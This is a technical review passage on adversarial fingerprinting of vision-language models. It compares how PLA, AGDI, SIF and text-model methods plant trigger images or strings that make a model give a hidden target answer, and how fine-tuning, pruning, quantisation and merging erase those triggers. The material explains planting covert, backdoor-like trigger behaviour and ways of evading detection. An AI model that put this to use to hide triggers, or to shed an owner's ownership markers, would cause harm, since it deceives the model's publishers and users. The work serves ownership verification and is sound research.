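The most realistic tests use fine-tuned models that other people made for their own purposes. Zhao and colleagues downloaded four such models from Hugging Face and fine-tuned eight more themselves.

On the four LLaVA-1.5 derivatives that the researchers trained in full, PLA's match rates were 49% for PaintingForm, 37% for MathV360K, 29% for V7W and 25% for TextVQA. The average was 35%, compared with 18% for random noise and 4% for the ordinary attack. Results on the public derivatives were very different.

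| Public derivative | Original model | Training data | Ordinary attack | Random noise attack | PLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaMix | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 259,000 varied instructions and answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TikZ | LLaVA-1.5-7B | About 10,000 diagrams with drawing code | 2% | 14% | 13% |
| GUI-Actor | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 1 million screenshots | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 767 grid puzzles | 51% | 67% | 79% |

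PLA did no better than random noise on three of the four fine-tuned models. The exception was the model trained on 767 puzzles, on which half of even the ordinary triggers worked. This seriously limits the evidence for PLA, because targeting resistance to fine-tuning is worth the extra effort only if it works better than noise on models like these.

The triggers could still be useful to the publisher on TikZ and GUI-Actor, where a set of 200 would give about 26 and 28 matches respectively, while unrelated models almost never match. On LlavaMix, the set would give none. If Zhao and colleagues sent 200 queries for PLA, as they did for their own method, the zero result means the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

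Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure on LlavaMix to realignment, meaning that training on a large collection of instructions and responses removes the shortcuts through which an adversarial picture produces an unrelated answer. This is plausible because LlavaMix contains question-answering, captioning and open-ended reasoning, so a model trained on it gets practice in giving sensible replies to almost anything a user might ask about a picture, including the trigger picture.

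The TikZ derivative resists most of the triggers, although its training set is about half the size of the PaintingForm set that Xia and colleagues used. Every example teaches the model to answer a picture with code, which could displace the target answer even if the model kept most of its original abilities. GUI-Actor learns to find and operate buttons on a screen, which is also very different from ordinary conversation about photographs.

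Other differences could have contributed. Zhao and colleagues describe the public derivatives' training data but not their learning rates or which parts of the model their makers trained. Some makers may also have trained the vision encoder, which stays unchanged in PLA's main experiments.

Longer training on the same data seems to weaken the triggers less than training on new data does. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 for one to five passes through three of the datasets and found that the match rates of their own triggers levelled off. They concluded that a user cannot escape detection by increasing the scale of fine-tuning. The test does not support a conclusion that broad, because a fifth pass through 28,000 examples gives the model no new data. None of these derivatives was trained on the scale of a commercial one such as Composer 2.

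### What could explain the differences

No one has yet varied the conditions one at a time, so the causes considered here are only possibilities. The table compares the settings most likely to matter.

| | Wang and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, LoRA | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Not used |
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
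| Examples per weight update, full fine-tuning | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Model learning rate in PLA's loop | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | As in PLA's official code |
| Clipping threshold in PLA's loop | 0.005 | 0.0005 | As in PLA's official code |
| Trigger questions | Five pairs | The same five pairs | A request for a description, in the published example |

**Attack settings.** Xia and colleagues evidently ran PLA with the settings of their own method, which adds a second objective to PLA's. When they removed that objective as a test, the match rates on ten derivatives were identical to those they list for PLA. The settings may make the copy resist too strongly for some pictures to converge, which would lower PLA's match rate. This cannot explain why the ordinary attack did better, because that attack never changes the weights.

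**Strength of the LoRA fine-tuning.** Gentler fine-tuning would help the ordinary attack. Two LoRA runs with the same learning rate and batch size can still differ in strength, because the rank, the scaling of the trained addition and the choice of layers also affect how much the model changes. However, gentler fine-tuning should also have helped the random noise attack, whose average hardly changed (22% in the original test and 20% in the re-run).

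Xia and colleagues may have tested derivatives that were easier to trigger, but used less suitable noise and PLA settings. An explanation that fits all three attacks would need both parts. The two groups could check this by running their triggers on each other's derivatives. If Wang and colleagues' ordinary triggers worked about 20% of the time on the newer derivatives, the difference would come from the fine-tuning. If they still failed, it would come from how each group made its triggers. The check would take only a few thousand queries and no new optimisation.

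**Strength of the full fine-tuning.** Here the settings clearly differ. Xia and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate and, with eight examples per update instead of four, half as many updates for the same data. For 28,000 examples and three passes, that means 10,500 updates at an average rate of about 0.000005. If successive updates were unrelated in direction, a typical weight would move about

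$$0.000005 \times \sqrt{10{,}500} \approx 0.0005$$

Both other groups used the higher learning rate, for which the earlier estimate was about 0.004. This difference may be one reason why ordinary triggers survived full fine-tuning about a third of the time on Qwen2-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, but only 2% to 4% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 in the other two papers. It cannot be the whole reason, because Zhao and colleagues also used the higher learning rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 36% of the ordinary triggers still worked on its V7W derivative.

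**The trigger question.** Zhao and colleagues' own fine-tuning followed the original settings, so their lower rates for PLA call for some other explanation. Their published example of a PLA trigger is a picture of a skier with the request "Describe the image in detail." and the target "CVPR conference". This is the kind of question on which PLA did worst in the original test, where its match rate was 40% under LoRA, compared with an average of 55% for all five pairs. Reducing the original full fine-tuning average in the same proportion gives

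$$52\% \times \frac{40}{55} \approx 38\%$$

which is close to the 35% that Zhao and colleagues found on the four LLaVA derivatives they trained themselves.

The agreement may be a coincidence. A less suitable question should also have hurt the random noise attack, but that attack averaged 18% on those four derivatives, slightly above the 16% in the original test. It is also unclear whether all of their PLA questions asked for descriptions. The questions' perplexity, a score for how surprising a text is to a language model, ranged from 28 to 74, so the wording must have varied.

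The question could matter even more on LlavaMix, because its training data includes captioning, which trains a model to describe pictures. A publisher might get a few matches with "Please stop." but none with a request for a description. Zhao and colleagues' result does not rule this out, and testing it would require only one new set of triggers.

Models often choose each token partly at random, so more randomness could disrupt the target answer. Xia and colleagues used moderate randomness for LLaVA-1.5. The model chose only from the most likely tokens that together made up half of the probability, so it always chose a target token with a probability above 50%. When Xia and colleagues varied these settings widely on derivatives of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, the match rates of their own triggers stayed within 1 point. Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain differences as large as 17 points,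 unless PLA's triggers are much more sensitive to it.

The scoring rule may have had a small effect. Xia and colleagues searched for the target's exact words in the answer, while the other two groups also accepted paraphrases. The stricter rule could have lowered PLA's rate in their test, but it would also have lowered the ordinary attack's.

**Size of the fine-tuning set.** In Xia and colleagues' LLaVA test, the three derivatives with fewer than 30,000 training examples had PLA match rates of 43% to 55%, while the two with more had rates of 18% and 21%. But on Qwen2-VL-2B, the largest dataset gave a higher rate than V7W or TextVQA under LoRA, and on InternVL3.5-2B the smallest dataset gave the lowest rate. Each dataset also has its own answer style, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of size from the effect of style.

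Dataset size probably does not explain the gap between the results of Wang and colleagues and those of Zhao and colleagues on the standard datasets. Zhao and colleagues list V7W at its full size of 327,929 questions, but report that no training run took more than about ten hours on a single H100. Three passes through all of V7W in that time would require processing 27 examples per second, which is implausibly fast for full fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter model. They presumably used a subset, as Xia and colleagues did.

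The size of LlavaMix remains a strong candidate explanation for the triggers' failure on it. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on random samples of 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 of the dataset's 259,000 examples and measuring the match rate after each run. A steady decline would suggest that the amount of training is the cause. If the triggers already failed after 10,000 examples, the variety of the instructions would be the more likely cause, and even a user with a small but varied dataset could escape detection unintentionally.

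## How have later methods changed the simulated resistance?

Two methods from 2026 try to improve on PLA's results, and both still optimise the picture against some form of simulated resistance. Adversarial-Guided Dual Injection (AGDI), which Xia and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, adds a second goal for the picture and simulates resistance to that too. Semantically In-Distribution Fingerprints (SIF), from Zhao and colleagues, disturbs the model's activations instead of its weights and replaces the odd target answer with a sensible one. Researchers working on text-only models have instead optimised their triggers against copies that have actually been fine-tuned.

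### AGDI adds a loss on the picture's CLIP features

CLIP has a text encoder as well as the vision encoder that LLaVA uses. Each can summarise its input as a single list of numbers, and CLIP's training made the lists for a photograph and its caption point in similar directions. AGDI uses this to measure how well the trigger image matches the target answer. If $u(x')$ is the list for the picture and $v(\hat{a})$ is the list for the target answer, the new loss is

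$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}(x') = -\frac{u(x')\cdot v(\hat{a})}{\lVert u(x')\rVert\,\lVert v(\hat{a})\rVert}$$

It equals −1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. AGDI adds it to the loss that PLA already uses, here called $\mathcal{L}_{\text{res}}$, and solves

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\Theta'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{res}}(x';\Theta') + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}(x';\Theta')$$

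with $\lambda = 1$. The loop is otherwise the same as PLA's, including the return to the original weights after each picture. The extra computation is small, because the vision encoder is a small part of the model and the target answer never changes.

Xia and colleagues compared AGDI with their own re-run of PLA on 40 derivatives, and AGDI had the higher match rate on every one. The table gives the averages.

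| Original model | Fine-tuning | PLA | AGDI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LoRA | 38% | 53% | 15 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Not specified | 45% | 57% | 12 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | LoRA | 57% | 64% | 7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Full | 49% | 54% | 5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | LoRA, specialist data | 73% | 76% | 3 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | LoRA | 39% | 43% | 4 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Full | 45% | 50% | 5 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | LoRA, specialist data | 55% | 60% | 5 |

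The gain is consistent but mostly modest, reaching double figures only on the two larger models. It may depend on how well PLA was tuned, since PLA evidently ran with AGDI's settings here. AGDI's 53% on LLaVA-1.5 is about what Wang and colleagues originally reported for PLA after LoRA (55%), though on different derivatives. Measuring how much the second loss helps would require choosing the best learning rate for each method separately.

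### Most of the gain does not come from new resistance

Xia and colleagues also removed parts of AGDI one at a time. These are the results on the five LoRA derivatives of LLaVA-1.5.

| Version | V7W | ST-VQA | TextVQA | PaintingForm | MathV360K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AGDI | 64% | 56% | 36% | 79% | 30% | 53% |
| Vision encoder's weights fixed | 60% | 55% | 29% | 70% | 29% | 49% |
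| No CLIP loss | 51% | 43% | 21% | 55% | 18% | 38% |
| Language model's weights fixed | 32% | 39% | 20% | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| No loss on the model's answer | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% | 1% |

Without the CLIP loss, AGDI is the same as PLA and has the same scores. The CLIP loss does not work alone, because a picture whose features match "Time flies so fast." does not make the model write that sentence. The language model's resistance matters most. Fixing the model's weights lowers the average to 25%, only about 5 points above the ordinary attack.

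The vision encoder's resistance adds much less. Keeping its weights fixed lowers the score by 4 to 9 points on three derivatives and by 1 point on the other two, where the difference could be chance.

The formulas help to explain this pattern. The CLIP loss depends on the picture, the vision encoder and the target text, and the language model plays no part in it. Its slope with respect to every language-model weight is therefore zero:

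$$\nabla_{\text{language}}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{res}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}\right) = \nabla_{\text{language}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{res}}$$

For a given picture and set of weights, the language model resists exactly as it does in PLA, provided AGDI clips each slope separately. Only the encoders can resist the CLIP loss, so nothing in LLaVA resists it when the vision encoder's weights are fixed. This version still beats PLA by 11 points on average. Most of AGDI's improvement therefore seems to come from optimising the picture for an additional goal, and rather little from imitating fine-tuning better.

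The CLIP loss probably has its main effect late in the search. Once the copy gives the target answer with high probability, the gradient of the answer loss is close to zero, so the CLIP loss determines which way many of the pixels move, even if its weight is small. This would explain why Xia and colleagues saw little change when they varied $\lambda$.

On Qwen2-VL-2B, simulating resistance in the vision encoder alone seems to have weakened the attack. The version with a fixed language model averaged 33%, compared with 39% for the ordinary attack, which has no simulated resistance. However, this version scored 20% on ST-VQA and 40% on TextVQA, while every other method that produced usable triggers did much better on ST-VQA. Someone may have swapped the two numbers. If so, all five rates would be slightly below the ordinary attack's. That would make sense if fine-tuning barely changes the encoder,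 because preparing the image for such changes would have weakened it with little benefit.

### Are CLIP features stable, or just frozen?

Xia and colleagues justify the CLIP loss by arguing that fine-tuning barely changes a model's image and text features, so all derivatives share them. For LLaVA-1.5 this may be trivially true, because Xia and colleagues describe its vision encoder as frozen, so its output for a given image cannot change.

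If the stability comes from freezing the vision encoder, it could disappear when a user trains the encoder too. It also cannot explain why AGDI beats PLA, because PLA's triggers and ordinary triggers pass through the same frozen encoder and get the same benefit.

Xia and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning on V7W or MathV360K changed the similarity between picture and target text, using 200 triggers for each of the five question-and-answer pairs. The change ranged from 0.5% to 9.3% and averaged about 4%. These changes are small, but they are hard to reconcile with a frozen encoder, which should produce no change at all. Either the encoder changed in the models they measured, or the calculation included some other part that did. They name the fine-tuning datasets for this test but not the original model. They also don't report how much other internal features changed, so readers can't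 tell whether a 4% change is unusually small.

The gain may also arise because lowering the CLIP loss makes the encoder represent the picture a little more like something the target text would describe. LLaVA's projector and language model learned to turn visual features into related words, and most fine-tuning on pictures preserves that ability. The target answer would then rely partly on a skill that users want to keep. Any such effect must be indirect, because CLIP compares a summary of the picture with the text, while LLaVA uses the separate lists for the 576 squares.

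A photograph with the target answer printed across it would be an extreme case of this, and would also work on unrelated models. AGDI's triggers have not shown this problem so far. Those made on LLaVA-1.5 produced no matches on four unrelated models, including LLaVA-1.6.

A researcher could separate the explanations by fine-tuning LLaVA twice on the same data, once with the vision encoder frozen and once with it trained. If AGDI's lead over PLA disappeared in the model with the trained encoder, then AGDI depends on the encoder being frozen. Simulating the encoder's resistance should also add more than 4 points in that model, because fine-tuning would actually change the encoder.

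### SIF disturbs activations instead of weights

SIF works on activations because a user's fine-tuning affects the model's answer only by changing them. A publisher can therefore imitate those changes without knowing which weights caused them.

Each round has two passes. The first runs the model normally on the current picture and computes the slope of the loss with respect to the activations $h_\ell$ in every layer $\ell$:

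$$g_\ell = \nabla_{h_\ell}\mathcal{L}(x')$$

These slopes show which changes would damage the trigger most. SIF scales them to a fixed total length $\rho$, which is 0.5 in the main experiments, and adds them to the activations in a second pass:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \rho\,\frac{g_\ell}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lVert g_j\rVert^2}}$$

It then recomputes the loss from $\tilde{h}_\ell$ and adjusts the pixels to lower it. To first order, the disturbance raises the loss by $\rho$ times the overall length of the slopes, the same kind of penalty as in the earlier worst-case formula for weights.

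The two kinds of resistance are more closely related than they look. Suppose that one layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, and that $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The slope with respect to the matrix is $gh^{\top}$, so an unclipped PLA step of size $\beta$ changes the output by

$$\beta\,(gh^{\top})h = \beta\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,g$$

This is a disturbance in the direction $g$, just as in SIF. The difference appears when the layer processes many tokens with the same matrix. The change in the output for token $s$ is then

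$$\beta\sum_t (h_t\cdot h_s)\,g_t$$

so a weight step that damages the trigger at one token also affects every token with a similar input. SIF can disturb each token independently, including in ways that no change of weights could produce. PLA's version is closer to what training can do, and SIF's is harsher for its size.

SIF's disturbance is small, though. In LLaVA-1.5, a picture, a question and an answer come to about 700 tokens, each with 4,096 activations in each of 32 layers, or about 92 million activations in total. If a disturbance of total length 0.5 is spread evenly across all of them, each changes by about 0.00005. In practice, the gradients will concentrate it on the most sensitive activations.

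SIF's disturbance also has the same length in every round, whereas PLA's resistance fades as the target answer becomes probable. SIF's resistance therefore doesn't depend on starting early, so someone could apply it to a finished trigger and continue the search.

Because the weights stay fixed, many images can share one model, as in the ordinary attack, provided the program scales the disturbance separately for each image.

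### A sensible answer with a hidden word pattern

SIF's larger departure from PLA is its target. The trigger question is an ordinary request, such as one to describe the picture, and the target is an ordinary description whose choice of words provides the evidence.

The publisher first uses a secret key to select half of the model's vocabulary as favoured tokens. It then has the original model describe the unaltered photograph while a program adds 4 to the score of every favoured token. This multiplies the odds of choosing a favoured token by $e^4$, or about 55, so a 50% probability becomes 98%. The resulting text still describes the photograph but contains far more favoured tokens than usual.

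The search then looks for a picture that makes the unmodified model write in the same way. It combines two losses with equal weight. One is the cross-entropy loss on the biased description $\hat{y}$, which keeps the answer on the subject. The other rewards any favoured token, whether or not it appears in that description:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pattern}}(x') = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_{v\in\mathcal{G}_t}\tilde{p}(v\mid x',\hat{q},y_{<t})$$

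Here $\mathcal{G}_t$ is the favoured list, and $\tilde{p}$ is the model's probability after discarding all but its 50 most likely tokens. This restriction keeps the search from promoting words that make no sense in the sentence.

To test a suspect model, the publisher counts the favoured tokens in its answer. In an answer of $T$ tokens, about half should be favoured by chance, and the score is

$$z = \frac{\text{favoured tokens} - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

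An answer of 100 tokens, 80 of them favoured, scores 6. If fine-tuning removes half of the surplus over the 50 expected by chance, 65 favoured tokens remain and the score is still 3. An odd answer cannot survive in part. If it has five tokens and the derivative keeps each with a probability of 80%, the whole answer appears only 33% of the time.

Fine-tuning is also less likely to suppress a sensible answer than an irrelevant one. The user's data may still change which suitable words the model prefers, but it doesn't systematically lower the probability of the whole reply.

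SIF did better than PLA on all twelve derivatives that Zhao and colleagues tested. It averaged 49% compared to PLA's 26% on the six derivatives of LLaVA-1.5, and 61% compared to 41% on the six derivatives of Qwen2.5-VL. On GUI-Actor, SIF reached 72%, compared with 14% for PLA.

### Separating the target from the resistance

Zhao and colleagues also ran SIF without its simulated disturbance. Comparing this run with their results for the ordinary attack and PLA allows the target and the resistance to be examined separately on three derivatives of LLaVA-1.5.

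| Method | Target | Resistance | LlavaMix | TikZ | MathV360K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | Odd answer | None | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PLA | Odd answer | In the weights | 0% | 13% | 37% |
| SIF without disturbance | Description with word pattern | None | 26% | 28% | 42% |
| SIF | Description with word pattern | In the activations | 31% | 37% | 49% |

Changing the target without any simulated resistance raised the match rate by 26 points on LlavaMix, 26 on TikZ and 42 on MathV360K. Adding the disturbance then raised it by a further 5, 9 and 7 points. SIF did better than PLA on all three even without resistance. If a publisher could make only one change to the ordinary attack, this evidence favours changing the target.

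When the target is an odd answer, simulated resistance helps much more on some derivatives than on others. PLA gained 37 points over the ordinary attack on MathV360K but nothing on LlavaMix. Perhaps resistance helps an odd answer survive narrow training, but not broad training on sensible replies. Combining PLA's changing weights with SIF's target, and SIF's disturbed activations with an odd answer, would test this. If the second combination also scored zero on LlavaMix, the odd answer would be the likely problem.

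One weakness of the comparison is that a match means different things for the two targets. An unrelated model almost never writes "ICLR Conference." by accident, but any long text has some score for the word pattern. For each trigger, Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among several unrelated models. They say this rules out false positives by construction, but it does so only for the models used to set the threshold.

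Suppose that a trigger has no effect at all on some derivative. The derivative's score is then roughly one more draw from the same distribution, and if $K$ models set the threshold, the chance that it exceeds all of them is

$$\frac{1}{K+1}$$

The match rate expected by chance is 20% if four models set the thresholds and 5% if nineteen do. The paper does not give this number, $K$, but it lists four unrelated models for each original in its reliability test. If those four also set the thresholds, most of the 26% on LlavaMix could be chance, and the zero rate on unrelated models would be guaranteed. The higher rates on other derivatives would be much less affected. Running LlavaMix on the unaltered photographs with the same thresholds would show how much of its 26% is chance, and would take 200 queries.

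Later work could also revisit the strength of the word pattern. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, studied a related method for text-only models that trains such a pattern into the weights for one kind of query, in this case French. A bias of 4, the same as in SIF, lowered an AI judge's average score for open-ended French writing from 7.76 to 3.73. SIF doesn't change the weights, so ordinary users never see this effect, but the trigger's answer may still read less naturally than it could.

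Hwang and colleagues point out that an owner can add up evidence over many answers, so each answer needs only a faint pattern. They biased only those favoured tokens that were already close to the model's first choice, and got a better balance between detection and quality. This approach might suit a trigger image, because small changes in score are easier to produce within the perturbation budget. But fine-tuning can also easily reverse a narrow lead, so SIF, though more natural, might work less well on derivatives.

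### Real fine-tuned copies as opponents

PLA, AGDI and SIF all approximate the effect of fine-tuning. A publisher can instead fine-tune a few copies of its own model, keep them fixed, and search for a trigger that works on all of them. Two groups have tried this with text-only models, where the trigger is a string of tokens rather than an image.

Tsai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *RoFL*, start from a string of very unlikely tokens and record the original model's own answer to it. They then alter the string to make that answer $y$ as probable as possible across several models $M$ and several system prompts $h$, the standing instructions that a service puts before a user's message:

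$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{M}\sum_{h}\log p_M(y\mid h,x)$$

One study compared triggers made on the original model alone with triggers made on the original and one or two fine-tuned copies. The researchers tested them on 20 derivatives they had fully fine-tuned themselves, five from each of four language models. The average match rate was 88% with the original alone, 92% with one copy added and 98% with two. These figures overstate the method's performance, because the copies used to make the triggers came from the same five tasks as the test models.

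A stricter test used copies fine-tuned on other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three datasets in succession. The success rate of triggers made on the original model alone fell to 88%, 75% and 63% after the three stages, while triggers made with one or two copies stayed at 100%.

The largest gain was on models made by other people. Across nine public derivatives of Llama 2 7B, including Chinese, Japanese and medical versions, the average success rate was 18% with the original alone, 36% with one copy and 60% with two. The rates move in steps of 20 points, so each derivative was probably tested with only five triggers, but a rise from 18% to 60% is still hard to attribute to chance. None of these triggers worked on any of five unrelated models. PLA's results had a similar gap between laboratory and public derivatives, and here real copies closed much of it.

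Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from PLA's inventors, found in *SRAF* that using a single copy can also fit the triggers too closely to that copy. They optimised strings on Llama-2-7B together with one public derivative at a time. When the derivative was a finance model, 94% of the triggers worked on that model but only 4% worked on CodeLlama, a derivative for programming. When they used CodeLlama instead, 80% worked on CodeLlama and few worked on the finance model.

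Their best partner was a version of Llama 2 cut down from 7 billion weights to 2.7 billion, rather than a fine-tuned model. The table gives average match rates on six fine-tuned derivatives not used in the search.

| Models and prompts used in the search | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Original model only | 9% |
| Original and one related model, averaged over different partners | 17% |
| Original and the cut-down model, with two prompt formats | 34% |

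Part of the last gain came from the second prompt format, since varying the format on the original model alone gave about 15%. Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that a partner's similarity to the original model poorly predicted how useful it was. WizardMath, whose weights are almost the same as Llama 2's, was one of the least useful, with average match rates below 10%. The cut-down model, which was much less similar, reached about 22%.

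This weakens the case for making the simulated derivatives realistic. WizardMath is a realistic derivative, but it may differ too little from the original to rule out fragile triggers. A user would be unlikely to sell anything like the cut-down model, but a trigger that works on it must work without most of the original's weights. PLA's short, adversarial weight changes may be useful for a similar reason, even if no real fine-tuning looks like them.

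Specificity fell as robustness increased. The average match rate on unrelated models rose from 0.3% with the original alone to 3.5% with the best combination, and reached 8% on one model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A publisher who optimises against very different relatives should therefore test more unrelated models.

### What real copies would cost for trigger images

Fine-tuning two copies of LLaVA at Zhao and colleagues' speed would take 6 to 20 hours on an H100, a ninth of the time needed for the eighteen copies considered earlier. The publisher could avoid this fine-tuning by downloading derivatives that other people have shared.

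The search would take longer if every round used all three models, the original and two copies. SIF's two passes take about 6 minutes per trigger, which suggests about 3 minutes for an ordinary attack and 9 minutes for an attack on all three models. A set of 200 triggers would then take 30 hours, compared with 20 for SIF. Using one randomly chosen model in each round would cut this to about 10 hours. At 16 bits per weight, the three models would need about 42 gigabytes, the same as PLA, but the same three could be used for many images.

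The text results may not carry over completely to images. A picture has hundreds of thousands of adjustable values, while the strings in SRAF have 64 tokens. The extra values make it easier to find one image that works on three models at once, but the search could also exploit a different weakness in each model, and the image might then fail on a fourth. Schaeffer and colleagues' success with several closely related models is encouraging, though they were trying to get past safety training.

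The choice of copies would matter as much as their number. Optimising the image on two models trained to give short answers about photographs would probably do little to make it work on a derivative that replies with drawing code. A better pair might be one model with a narrow, unusual answer style and one trained on varied instructions. PLA's resistance could also start from these copies, so that the image has to overcome both the changes that real training produces and a targeted attempt to suppress the target answer.

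LlavaMix would be a good test case if the publisher kept it and its training data out of the search. If images optimised to produce odd answers on other broadly trained copies began to work on LlavaMix, PLA's failure there would be due to poor simulation. If they still scored zero, better simulated opponents would not be enough, and the publisher would need a target more like SIF's.

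## Do the triggers still work if the model, the image or the answer is also altered?

Besides fine-tuning the model, an unlicensed user can shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, compress the pictures that customers send, or check answers before returning them. PLA's triggers usually survive modest changes to the weights, although the test results for LLaVA-1.5 conflict. Altering the picture is a bigger threat to the triggers, because PLA's optimisation loop doesn't prepare them for it. Checking answers is a bigger threat still, because an irrelevant reply is easy to spot.

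### Pruning and noise in the weights

Wang and colleagues pruned three fully fine-tuned derivatives of LLaVA-1.5 by removing the smallest 10% of the language model's weights. Xia and colleagues removed 10%, 20% or 30% from three LoRA derivatives. Zhao and colleagues removed 20%, apparently without fine-tuning the model first, since they name only the original models for this test. The table gives PLA's match rates on LLaVA-1.5, using Xia and colleagues' results for 20% pruning.

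| Test | Model | Weights removed | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ST-VQA derivative | 10% | 53% | 38% |
| Wang and colleagues | PaintingForm derivative | 10% | 71% | 49% |
| Wang and colleagues | ChEBI-20 derivative | 10% | 58% | 41% |
| Xia and colleagues | ST-VQA derivative | 20% | 43% | 35% |
| Xia and colleagues | PaintingForm derivative | 20% | 55% | 42% |
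| Xia and colleagues | V7W derivative | 20% | 51% | 38% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Original model | 20% | Probably over 90% | 11% |

In the first two tests, the triggers kept between two thirds and four fifths of their matches. In the third, they lost nearly all of them, even though the model should have been easier to trigger. Zhao and colleagues still got a match rate of 84% after the same pruning on Qwen2.5-VL.

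The groups also disagree about which layers matter. Wang and colleagues found that pruning the attention layers harmed the triggers slightly more than pruning the feed-forward layers. In Zhao and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5, 90% of the triggers survived pruning of the attention layers, but only 24% survived pruning of the feed-forward layers.

Results for random noise in the weights conflict in a similar way. When Wang and colleagues added noise at 10% of the size of the original weights, PLA lost 10 to 15 points on the same three derivatives. Zhao and colleagues added noise of 0.002, which is also about 10% if a typical weight is around 0.02, but only 13% of PLA's triggers still worked on LLaVA-1.5.

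The difference may come from how each group chose the weights to prune. Removing the smallest 20% within each matrix takes the same share from every matrix, while applying a single cut-off to the whole model can take far more from matrices with small weights. But this would not explain the results for noise. Zhao and colleagues' triggers also seem to have used requests for a description, which did worst after fine-tuning and may be fragile in other ways. Running both groups' triggers on the same pruned model would show whether the triggers or the pruning caused the difference.

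Xia and colleagues also tried Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. On the PaintingForm derivative, removing 30% of the weights by size left PLA with a rate of 26%, while removing the same share with Wanda left it with 14%. The rate may be lower with Wanda because it measures inputs on ordinary examples, so it tends to keep the weights that ordinary use depends on without protecting those that matter mainly for the trigger. However, the two methods gave almost the same results at 30% on the other two derivatives.

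All three papers report match rates for the pruned models but not their accuracy on ordinary questions. Pruning that removes the trigger is of little use to the user if it also leaves the model unable to answer those questions well.

### Storing the weights less precisely

Quantisation is the most likely of these changes, because it saves memory. At 4 bits per weight, LLaVA-1.5-7B takes about 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14. Each 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so the rounding is coarse.

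Zhao and colleagues quantised the original models without fine-tuning them. At 8 bits, most of PLA's triggers kept working. At 4 bits, 76% still worked on Qwen2.5-VL and 40% on LLaVA-1.5, where the rate was only 9 points higher than for ordinary triggers.

Estimating how far each change moves a typical weight makes it possible to compare these results with those for pruning and noise. The estimates below assume that the weights follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.02. Pruning 20% of the weights changes them less than the percentage suggests, because the removed weights are all smaller than about a quarter of the typical size.

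| Change to the original model | Rough size of the change, relative to a typical weight | PLA on LLaVA-1.5 | PLA on Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantisation | 1% | 79% | 94% |
| Pruning 20% | 7% | 11% | 84% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 9% | 40% | 76% |
| Noise of 0.002 | 10% | 13% | 68% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the match rate falls steadily as the change grows. On LLaVA-1.5, pruning lowers the match rate far more than the size of the change would suggest, which is another reason to replicate that result.

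Zhao and colleagues attribute Qwen's tolerance of quantisation to low-precision data in its training. That can't be the whole reason, because Qwen's triggers also survived pruning and noise much better than LLaVA's.

A real unlicensed user would probably fine-tune first and quantise afterwards. Xia and colleagues quantised five fine-tuned derivatives each of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL to 8 bits, and report that AGDI lost very little. For PLA at 4 bits, the effect can only be estimated roughly by combining separate tests. PLA's match rate averaged 35% on the four LLaVA derivatives that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves. If quantisation to 4 bits removed 60% of those matches, the rate would fall to about 14%. The true rate may be higher, because triggers that survive fine-tuning probably tolerate rounding better by giving the target answer a larger lead.

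### Merging two derivatives

Users can also combine two fine-tuned models into one without further training. Linear merging averages their weights. If fine-tuning moved the two models by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ from the same original, the result is

$$\Theta_{\text{merged}} = \Theta + \frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}{2}$$

If the two changes have equal length and are perpendicular, the merged model is 71% as far from the original as either parent. A trigger made on the original should therefore be more likely to work on the merged model than on either parent.

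Xia and colleagues merged the V7W derivative of Qwen2-VL-2B with each of four other derivatives. They used linear merging and TIES, a method that keeps only each model's largest weight changes and, where the two models changed a weight in opposite directions, keeps the larger change. The table compares the average results of the four merged models with those of the four derivatives before merging.

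| Triggers | Fine-tuning | Before merging | Linear merging | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA | LoRA | 59% | 58% | 47% |
| PLA | Full | 50% | 57% | 46% |
| AGDI | LoRA | 67% | 63% | 49% |
| AGDI | Full | 56% | 62% | 48% |

Linear merging did not lower PLA's match rate on average. In one case, PLA matched 62% of the time on the merged model, compared with 38% on its fully fine-tuned MathV360K parent and 43% on its V7W parent. This fits the idea that averaging brings the weights back towards the original. TIES prevents opposing changes from cancelling, so its merged weights probably stay further from the original. PLA's match rate was about 11 points lower with TIES than with linear merging.

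Both models merged in these tests came from the same original model. Merging LLaVA's language model with a text-only model also derived from Llama 2 would be a harder test.

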